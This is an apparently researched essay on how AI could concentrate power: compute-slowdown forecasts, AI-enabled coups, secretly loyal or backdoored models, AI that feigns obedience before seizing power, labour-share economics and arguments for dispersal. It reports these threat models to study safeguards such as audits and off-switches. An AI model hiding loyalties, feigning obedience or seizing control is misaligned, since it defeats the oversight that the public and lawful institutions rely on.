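The effect of a compute shortage on the date of human-level AI depends mostly on when the shortage begins. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to compute:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute growth slows from quadrupling to doubling each year, its exponential growth rate halves, and each further doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but levelled off slightly at the top.

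They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Applying the same rule to a halving of compute growth gives:

| Arrival if compute stays on trend | Delay if growth halves at the start of 2027 | Delay if growth halves at the start of 2029 |
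|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 year | None |
| Start of 2030 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Start of 2033 | 6 years | 4 years |

These delays are probably too long if AI is already doing a useful share of the research. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to better methods, so they exclude the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports. In Greenblatt's formula, extra AI labour could make up for some of the missing chips. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, however, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that about six years' worth of progress could then take 20 to 25 years.

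If AI were otherwise on track to surpass human intelligence by 2030, local votes and a shortage of training text would most likely delay it by months. A pause by one company or country would most likely do the same, since its rivals would catch up within about a year. Limits on chips and electricity would probably delay it by months, up to a year or so, because they are unlikely to slow the leading companies much before 2029. They would delay it by years only if AI were still far from surpassing human intelligence by then.

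A funding collapse in 2027, before companies had installed most of the hardware now on order, could delay the 2030 date by one to three years. Only a verified agreement between the United States and China could reliably delay it longer. The two governments would have to sign that agreement well before Plan A's date of 2029 to affect the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

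## How a small group could use AI to take or keep political power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The claim that AI will concentrate power rests on the idea that AI could remove this need. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very rapid AI progress, has developed this argument in detail. In its report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to outperform top human experts could let one person or a very small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

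Such a concentration of power would be a sharp break with the present. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest economy accounts for at most a quarter of global GDP, and the largest company accounts for less than 1%.

### Why a coup needs other people

Tom Davidson describes two main kinds of coup in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, part of the armed forces suddenly and illegally replaces the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the limits on their power step by step, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian,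 but it is hard to name the day it changed.

Military coups can succeed with only a small part of the army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh attributes this to soldiers' expectations of each other. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most try to end up on the winning side. One officer's choice hardly affects the outcome. If both sides would punish their opponents equally, an officer who cares only about avoiding punishment should join the plotters once they seem more likely than not to win, whatever the officer thinks of them. A government that most of the army supports can therefore fall if each officer wrongly believes the others have deserted it. In a mature democracy the same reasoning protects the government, because soldiers expect their colleagues to obey the constitution.

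Plotters also have to govern after taking power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could remove this limit by replacing the people who stopped cooperating.

### How AI could weaken the existing checks

Davidson and his coauthors identify three risk factors, each of which weakens a different check on power. One is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Officials can resist an unlawful order by resigning, leaking it or carrying it out slowly, but AI trained to put the leader's wishes first would do none of these things.

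The authors worry more about gaps in the rules for AI systems than about slavishly obedient AI, which they don't expect armies or companies to build by default. An army might train its systems to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. Today's military AI follows instructions and relies on human operators to judge whether they are legal, which won't work if there are no human operators. Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow the president's orders. A war or an emergency would also give governments a reason to deploy such systems before anyone had settled these questions.

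AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else, which would make inspection less effective. Davidson and colleagues consider the executives of a leading AI company the most likely source of hidden loyalties, though an official, an employee or a foreign government could also be responsible. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged this deception basic and easy to discover, and producing it took so much technical work that coworkers would probably notice. If AI did the research, fewer people would be there to notice, and one compromised generation of models could help build the next. Detection methods might improve just as quickly, but an outside auditor would probably have weaker AI than the company under audit and might not see all the training data.

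The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would make it harder for rivals to restrain a powerful person. Opposition parties, courts and competing companies can do this partly because they can hire lawyers and strategists as good as that person's own. They would no longer be evenly matched if only that person had millions of AI advisers better than any human expert.

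The paper predicts that access to the best AI models will narrow in two ways. The number of leading developers could shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's research, or as a government merges several projects into one. Within each developer, fewer people might have access. Security rules would restrict dangerous capabilities, while a chief executive or head of state might insist on unrestricted use. Automation would also replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs.

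Each risk factor makes the others worse. A chief executive whose research staff consisted of obedient AI could order it to build hidden loyalties into later models without any employee knowing. A president with sole use of a superhuman AI adviser could use it to help persuade the army to adopt systems loyal to the president.

Making AI obedient doesn't remove the danger of a coup by a small group, and may even make one possible. In a post introducing their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare such a coup with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. The three researchers think a group might also seize power using AI that only pretended to obey, then lose that power to the AI.

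### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want rules, technical measures to enforce them, and enough independent organisations to notice if somebody breaks them. Their main proposals each have an obvious weakness, most of which they acknowledge:

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power | Openly loyal AI | People may disagree about what the law requires |
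| Divide command of autonomous weapons, or require several officials to approve an order | Openly loyal AI | Commanders may object that it slows them down |
| Use AI from several independent developers for military systems | Hidden loyalties | Fails if the suppliers all design their products with one company's AI |
| Give outside auditors access to a model's internals, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | The auditors may have weaker AI than the company |
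| Share strong capabilities with auditors, legislators and opposition parties | Exclusive access | Some capabilities, such as weapons research, are dangerous to share |

Proposed safeguards inside AI companies include keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and designing security measures that also apply to the most senior executives. Another proposal is to give autonomous weapons an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. A more tentative proposal is to ban the use of such weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could respond to a domestic uprising.

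Training AI to stand aside in a crisis would not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that if 10% of an army's systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing by default, the 10% could decide the outcome. The other systems would need some way to recognise and defend the lawful government, which requires political judgement that people are reluctant to leave to machines.

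The report concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they would still help, partly because some of them, such as contract terms, need another party's agreement to change. It also suggests that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so making it harder could prevent most attempts. Finally, it argues that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people should want protection against everyone else. This last reason is the weakest, because the president of the leading country and the head of the leading AI company already have a fair idea that it might be them.

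The safeguards conflict with some proposals for making AI safer in other ways. Merging a country's AI companies into one secure national project could end the race between them and make theft harder. But the government and army would then depend on a single supplier, and nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems. The paper recommends avoiding such a merger unless other dangers require it.

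### One author's estimates

No survey has produced a good estimate of how likely a small group is to take control. The forum user nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a late November 2026 post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

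Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. Two routes contribute the most:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Power in such a country is already in few hands, so its leaders would need to defeat foreign rivals rather than overthrow their own government.
- The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company would supply the AI, and the head of government would supply legal authority and control of the security forces.

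Routes led by company heads add up to only about 8% in nonplus's estimate, mainly because a company would also have to overcome its own government, which would probably notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to intervene. A head of government already commands the police and the army, and can present each new step as an official act.

The total depends heavily on the condition about superintelligence and obedient AI. Someone who gave superintelligence this century a 70% chance, and reliable control of it a 50% chance, would get about 8% for the whole risk (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23) and under 3% for the company routes. These figures leave out the risk that small groups might take control in worlds that don't meet the condition. They also cover the rest of the century, so 23% is not the chance of a takeover by 2030.

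All these numbers are personal judgements. The author combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Such models can magnify small differences of opinion. If a route had four necessary steps, giving each a 50% chance would make the overall chance 6%, while giving each 60% would make it 13%. The ranking of governments above companies is more useful than the exact percentages, because the reason for it doesn't depend on them.

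Even that ranking is open to dispute. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the army and police might come to rely on one company's AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. A reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch influencing how companies trained their models and when they released them.

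The disagreement is largely about timing. While a government's security forces still consist mostly of people, it can arrest a company's executives or cut off the electricity to a data centre. It would lose those options if it waited until its forces couldn't operate without the company's help. In Linch's scenario, a company couldn't take over, but the danger would move to the executive branch, which is consistent with the estimates.

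### From a short lead to lasting dominance

A group that took over one country would still face every other country. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. Cotra explains how the feedback loop in AI research could let one of them, or a government that controlled it, dominate the world even if its lead grew no longer.

A lead of a few months in AI is dangerous only if automating research greatly speeds up progress. Suppose one company automates its research three months before its nearest rival, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but its systems now differ from the leader's as much as 2024 systems differ from 2026 ones. If automation only doubled the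 pace, the same lead would equal six months of ordinary progress, which most institutions could probably cope with.

The leader could also lose its advantage if rivals copied its advances, as in Gan's model, or stole them, as Lifland and colleagues fear. Secrecy would make copying and theft harder. Davidson and colleagues add that the leader could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. They think a government could give its project a lead of many years by centralising AI development.

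The next step is to use better AI to gain control over other countries. In the post introducing their report, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the country with the most advanced AI first. But a group could take over a country that has no AI lead over its foreign rivals. If China and the United States had equally advanced AI, the new rulers after a successful coup in one would face an equal, and possibly more determined, opponent in the other.

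Control of space is one way a temporary advantage might become permanent. Forethought's *ForeWord* reports in the notes to a November podcast that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss whether the country could use this lead to shut rivals out of space, and whether interceptors in orbit could undermine nuclear deterrence by shooting down missiles. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. His prediction depends on who is in charge, and that might be a group that has just taken power in a coup.

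Past dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or his supporters changed sides. Davidson and colleagues think rulers could use advanced AI to keep either event from ending their regime, by replacing even their closest allies and building systems that keep pursuing their goals far into the future. Their rule would then be entrenched enough to meet that part of Stead and Hobbs' definition of extreme concentration of power. But this would require AI that keeps following one person's wishes for generations, through changes that person never foresaw, and nobody has shown how to build it.

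Cotra is interested in two legal requirements to keep one company from becoming this powerful. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check both. Keeping several companies at a similar level might also work, but she warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

The sales requirement conflicts with the Forethought report, which recommends withholding weapons research and some hacking capabilities from the public. It might also do less to equalise power than it seems to. James Tillman argues in Forethought's newsletter that some recent models' results keep improving when they use far more compute on a single task than they ever used on one in training. If he's right, a company with a million chips could get results that a customer with a hundred chips couldn't get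 from the same model.

### Which parts need superintelligence

Davidson and his coauthors wrote in 2025 that all three of their risk factors require AI much more capable than the systems of the time. Some parts of the argument require less than others:

| Part of the argument | AI it requires | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and selective enforcement of laws | AI that can search and sort records on a large scale, with people to act on the results | Possible with present systems |
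| Replacing officials who might refuse orders | AI that can reliably do most office work | The best-scoring agent completes about 16% of freelance projects |
| Hidden loyalties that survive a thorough audit | AI that does most AI research | Known examples are experimental |
| Replacing soldiers | Large numbers of robots as capable as people | Robots are slow and still fail at most real-world tasks |
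| Outmanoeuvring all rivals at once | AI far beyond human experts, under one group's control | Leading companies are months apart |
| Ruling without any human supporters | AI and robots that can run nearly the whole economy | Not close |

Selective enforcement is the most immediate concern. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A tax office that can examine only one return in a hundred has to choose its targets, and choosing an unusual number of opposition donors would attract attention. With cheap AI labour, it could examine every return and pursue only the violations by opponents. This would require no new law, but prosecutors would still have to bring the cases and judges would still have to convict. Present AI can therefore strengthen a leader who already has loyal people in these posts, but it can't yet replace those people.

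A small group might be able to take or keep political power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of people control the important political decisions because they shape what everyone else reads and believes. Present AI systems could already contribute to this, though they could also help citizens counter it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether citizens can choose their own AI or have to use one that the government controls.

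### What scholars of coups would dispute

Coups in rich democracies are very rare. According to the Forethought report, there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but a London School of Economics article on coup risk says that more than 90% of coups have taken place under non-democratic governments. The most vulnerable countries mix democratic and autocratic features. Their opposition parties don't trust the elections, and their officers think the public might accept a takeover.

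Given this record, a political scientist could reasonably put the probability of a military coup in the United States or Britain close to zero. Davidson accepts the record but attributes it to soldiers being loyal to the constitution and expecting the same of each other, and thinks AI could remove that safeguard. The historical rate is therefore a good guide only while armies consist mainly of people. It is also less reassuring about executive coups, which Davidson considers more plausible in established democracies even without AI.

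The same evidence suggests that AI might make coups rarer in some countries. According to the LSE article, full autocracies already use surveillance and networks of loyalists to stop plotters from organising. Better surveillance would make plotters easier to stop, so dictators could become harder to remove while coups became rarer. The number of coups would then be a bad measure of whether AI was concentrating power.

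Failed coups can also concentrate power. Leaders who are already becoming more autocratic often use a failed attempt to justify purges and restrictions on civil liberties, as coup scholars writing in Small Wars Journal say happened in Turkey. So even if a safeguard stopped an AI company from seizing power, a president could use the attempt to justify taking emergency control of the company's models. The Forethought report proposes sharing such models with legislators and opposition parties. That sharing would matter most after a failed coup, when a president would also have the best excuse to suspend it.

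Scholars could also doubt that rulers will ever stop needing people's cooperation. Replacing 90% of a country's workers might give the other 10% more leverage, because everything would still stop if they stopped working. The few technicians who could repair the power grid or the data centres could strike more effectively than any ordinary workforce. They would lose this leverage only when machines could do all of these jobs too, which could be years after AI had surpassed human experts at intellectual work. A ruler who seized power before then would still have to keep those people willing to work.

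## How replacing human labour could concentrate wealth and influence

Workers could also lose their leverage without anyone plotting against them or breaking a law, because employers automate jobs to cut costs. If AI and its hardware can do most jobs, employers will pay less in wages and more to the owners of chips, robots and AI companies. Governments will then raise more of their revenue from company profits and less from people's wages, so they will lose less revenue if they neglect their citizens.

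### Labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has stayed around 60% of GDP in the United States for over a century. Whether AI lowers it depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra machines make workers more valuable when σ is below 1, because machines are then of little use without workers, but they mostly compete with workers when σ is above 1.

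Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of machines. The number of machines then grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same. In the standard formula,

owners' income ÷ wages = (40 ÷ 60) × 10^(1 − 1/σ)

| Elasticity of substitution | Total income | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 94% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 60% |
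| 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 32% |
| Perfect substitutes | 460 | 60 | 400 | 13% |

In the top row, the owners lose three-quarters of their income despite having ten times as many machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares such owners to people who own the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until water is almost free. In the bottom row, total wages don't fall, but the workers' share drops from 60% to 13%. Wages could fall too if the machines became cheaper, because employers wouldn't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

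In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the labour share to fall towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. As long as some essential tasks need people, pay for that work rises and the labour share eventually recovers. Under full automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Even AI software earns a shrinking share, because it is easy to copy and hardware becomes the bottleneck. This assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, so a developer with a monopoly might keep more.

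Capital has far fewer owners than labour. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel therefore think income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate, and would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

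### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society as a whole in a similar way. People now influence the economy, culture and government deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues consider being needed the more important source of influence, because people's everyday work and spending drive most of the economy and governments depend on their citizens' cooperation.

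Companies make what people want to buy with their wages, and consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If wages dwindled, companies would have less reason to make things for ordinary people and more reason to supply whoever owned or ran the AI. Ordinary people might stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and ordinary people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was rich.

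Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's work could keep such ideas going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. A short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

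Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and AI could reduce that dependence. AI could also write laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems could make each other worse just as easily as they could correct each other. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and automate more. Even well-meant corrections can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone else, it restores people's incomes but leaves them relying for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

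In the paper's most extreme scenarios, companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI systems that even the owners lose control. This danger differs from oligarchy because no small group ends up in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument also lacks measurements. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no outside reference point for judging how well many of these systems serve people's interests.

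### Oil states and democratic bargains

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to invest less in their people, because schools and fair courts don't increase oil production. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have the same incentive, and AI, unlike oil, could also replace its soldiers and officials.

Norway is a counterexample, a rich oil producer that has remained a democracy. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar considers two explanations. Norway's institutions may have been strong enough before the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might also cope with AI. Or Norway may depend less on oil, which she says provides roughly 30% of its revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI would eventually provide nearly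 all government revenue, a far larger share than Norway gets from oil.

Oil money doesn't always lead to neglect, even under a dictator. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much the rulers feared revolt.

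That explanation is close to a theory of democracy by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When workers threaten to revolt, a wealthy elite can promise to share its wealth, but it could break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving workers the vote makes the promise harder to break. On this theory, a government funded entirely by AI taxes could stay democratic as long as its citizens could still threaten it. AI-run surveillance and policing would therefore be more dangerous than the change in tax revenue, whereas the oil analogy suggests that the change in tax revenue is the greater danger.

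Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. In her illustration, political parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours people those companies approve of. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This scenario would require far more capable AI than today's. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power.

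### Whether developers or users get the gains

Competition will decide how much of the income from AI stays with its developers. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as an advantage for large firms. A $1 billion training bill comes to $100 per customer for a firm with 10 million customers, but $10 for a firm with 100 million. The larger firm can charge less and still make a profit, which would eventually favour a monopoly.

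The early AI market became less concentrated. In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra (2024), *Concentrating Intelligence*, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra still warn that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

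AI developers' profits depend heavily on how easily customers can switch between them. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), developers whose customers can switch freely undercut each other until they earn nothing and leave the market. Customers who have built their systems around one developer's AI can't switch so easily. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on the economics of switching costs, in which a supplier first spends heavily to win customers and later profits from those it has locked in.

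Software developers switch models very quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can do so by editing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a leading model's share of revenue there halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. But these buyers can switch unusually easily, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts.

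Other evidence suggests that customers are more loyal. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that over half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet handled under 30% of the text. Ramp's *AI adoption surges past 50%, and it’s changing the software market* (spring 2026) reported that Anthropic's share of paying business customers had risen from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter. OpenAI's share fell only from 36.8% to 35.2%, so most of Anthropic's new customers probably hadn't left OpenAI.

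A few companies can take most of the income even when new models quickly replace old ones. A developer has to keep paying for new models to hold its position, and few can afford to. In Zhang and colleagues' data, ten model versions accounted for 88% of paid revenue in the median week. Strong competition would pass more of the gains to the businesses and consumers who use AI. But workers who had lost their wages would need some other income to benefit from lower prices.

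### Why automation raised wages in the past

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and wages have risen enormously over that time. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, Long (2026) argues that the worry about AI eroding the tax base is overstated, and advises governments not to change their taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. Trammell and Patel accept that this was true in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies.

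They reply that those estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. The past is therefore a good guide only while AI leaves some essential work to people. This condition, which the optimists' argument depends on, holds today because AI still fails most complete freelance projects and most tasks on real robots.

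### Ways to spread ownership

Governments could let AI generate income and then redistribute it. A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount, while universal basic capital would give everyone a stake they couldn't sell in companies or an investment fund. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood also assess public wealth funds, windfall clauses (under which companies promise to share exceptional profits), and taxes on robots, computing power and tokens.

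A simple calculation shows how high a tax might have to be. If all income came from capital, and the government taxed it at a flat rate and paid the money out equally, then

Gini of income = (1 − tax rate) × Gini of capital income

If capital income were as unequal as American wealth is now, a 44% tax would hold income inequality at today's Gini coefficient of 0.42. If the Gini of capital income reached 0.95, the tax would have to be 56%. These rates are high but not absurd. They would be enough only if owners didn't hide their capital or move it abroad, which is why Growiec and colleagues think such taxes would often need international cooperation.

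Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by a capital tax, which would grow with capital income. A tax on tokens could reduce inequality at first, but it would raise less and less revenue if most of the income went to hardware. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the right policy also depends on how competitive the AI industry is, and a policy that leaves everybody better off at one stage may fail at the next.

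Redistributing wealth wouldn't necessarily give people more power. Hadshar expects some redistribution, but points out that workers can strike, while people who live on state payments have nothing to withhold. A stake in a public fund might be harder to take away than a monthly payment, especially if courts protected it as property, but a government that controlled the courts could still cancel it. Countries without AI companies or data centres would have little to tax, and Hadshar notes that rich countries now send very little of their wealth to poor ones.

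### Whether voters can act in time

People will still be able to vote when automation begins, and they could use their votes to protect themselves. Democratic governments already look after pensioners and unemployed people, who vote but produce little taxable income. This is good evidence against a crude version of the oil analogy, in which governments serve only people who bring in money.

However, pensioners live in countries where the government still needs the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries holding back automation could fall behind their rivals, and that AI companies would have growing sums to spend on changing voters' minds. Slow automation would give voters more time to pass protective laws, but over that time new generations of leaders could stop caring about people they no longer needed. Voters probably have the best chance of passing such laws early,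 while most of them still have jobs and can strike.

### What could be tested before 2030

The labour share is the most direct test. Trammell and Patel say that capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, so a rise well above 40% in several of them would be strong evidence that AI was replacing workers. Researchers would have to use the same definition each time, because measures that leave out self-employed people give a lower labour share. Rising wages would be weaker evidence against the theory, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simulation, wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

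Tax records could show whether governments are starting to resemble oil states. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, far below the 30% that Norway gets from oil. Business payments data could show whether customers still switch AI developers as AI takes over more of their work. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture it produces.

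Nobody will be able to test the political half of the argument by 2030 unless automation is very fast. Governments would first have to stop depending on their citizens' work and taxes, and any resulting neglect of citizens might take another generation to appear. An earlier sign would be a government failing to pass a popular law to share AI income because AI companies opposed it, although wealthy industries have blocked popular laws before.

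## Reasons to expect power to stay dispersed

The danger is greatest if few people control the best AI, whether a small group seizes power or workers gradually lose their leverage. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries that control could become this concentrated by default. But in *All Watched Over* (2026) he argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose a different outcome. Others think competition, cheap AI and existing governments will probably keep power divided anyway.

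### Whether rivals can catch up in time

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it fairly unlikely that a single AI will end up in control of everything. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that the leader's AI would have to double in capability in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. If the rival follows the same path a fixed time behind, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

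A leader three months ahead of its rival would have AI 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubled every six months, 8 times as capable if it doubled every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every half month.

Millidge argues that recursive self-improvement would be slower than its early theorists imagined. They expected doubling times of seconds to hours because they assumed AI would think as fast as a processor runs. He points out that today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. At that pace, a lead of a few months would allow only about one round of improvement. He accepts that AI could improve faster if it learned new skills without retraining, or rewrote the software around the model.

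The leader would also have to turn better AI into control over its rivals before they caught up. Millidge doubts that the leader could gain enough political influence or buy up the world's chips within months. A cyberattack that secretly corrupted rivals' training runs would be quicker. A close race therefore prevents concentration only if the companies just behind can defend their computers against a more capable attacker.

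Rivals could also join forces against the leader. If the leader had 40% of the world's AI strength and three rivals had 20% each, the leader could beat any one of them but not all three together. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, where players form alliances against whoever is winning. But those players can talk instantly, which he admits states couldn't do for most of history. They also don't have to guess what a company is keeping on its own servers.

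Millidge's doubts about compounding progress look weaker now than when he published them in January. He thought faster progress would need ever more resources, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If AI becomes able to improve itself recursively, even a narrow lead could be decisive, according to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

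Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, simulated when a lead fades and when it grows. His model has two economies, one of which starts ahead for three to 24 months. A lead in AI quality helps the leader use more AI, and using more AI helps the leader improve it. Copying by the other side works against both. When neither side is short of chips, the lead fades if

fading of quality lead × fading of usage lead > gain in quality from use × gain in use from quality

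Suppose copying erodes both leads at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the left side is 0.04. If the gains on the right are 0.1 and 0.3, their product is 0.03 and the lead fades. If the first gain rises to 0.2, the product is 0.06 and the lead grows. Nobody has measured either gain, so Sytsma tried values from 0 to 1. These are his results after 20 years when investment adjusts quickly:

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
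|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A short head start made extreme dominance less common, but it didn't make the gap any more likely to close. This weakens any argument that relies on close races alone. The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of his runs, he assumed that a lead in AI quality would widen by itself. The model also leaves out alliances and most government responses, which are central to the case for dispersal.

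Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, which took about ten years on average. The follower would have to act early in that period. Once the leader had five times the follower's income, even strict controls on chips and supplies prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of these cases. Without self-reinforcing progress, the same controls worked 93% of the time.

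### Cheap models that nobody can recall

Computers were once at least as centralised as AI is now. Barak recalls that in the 1960s they were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that would free people from large institutions, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

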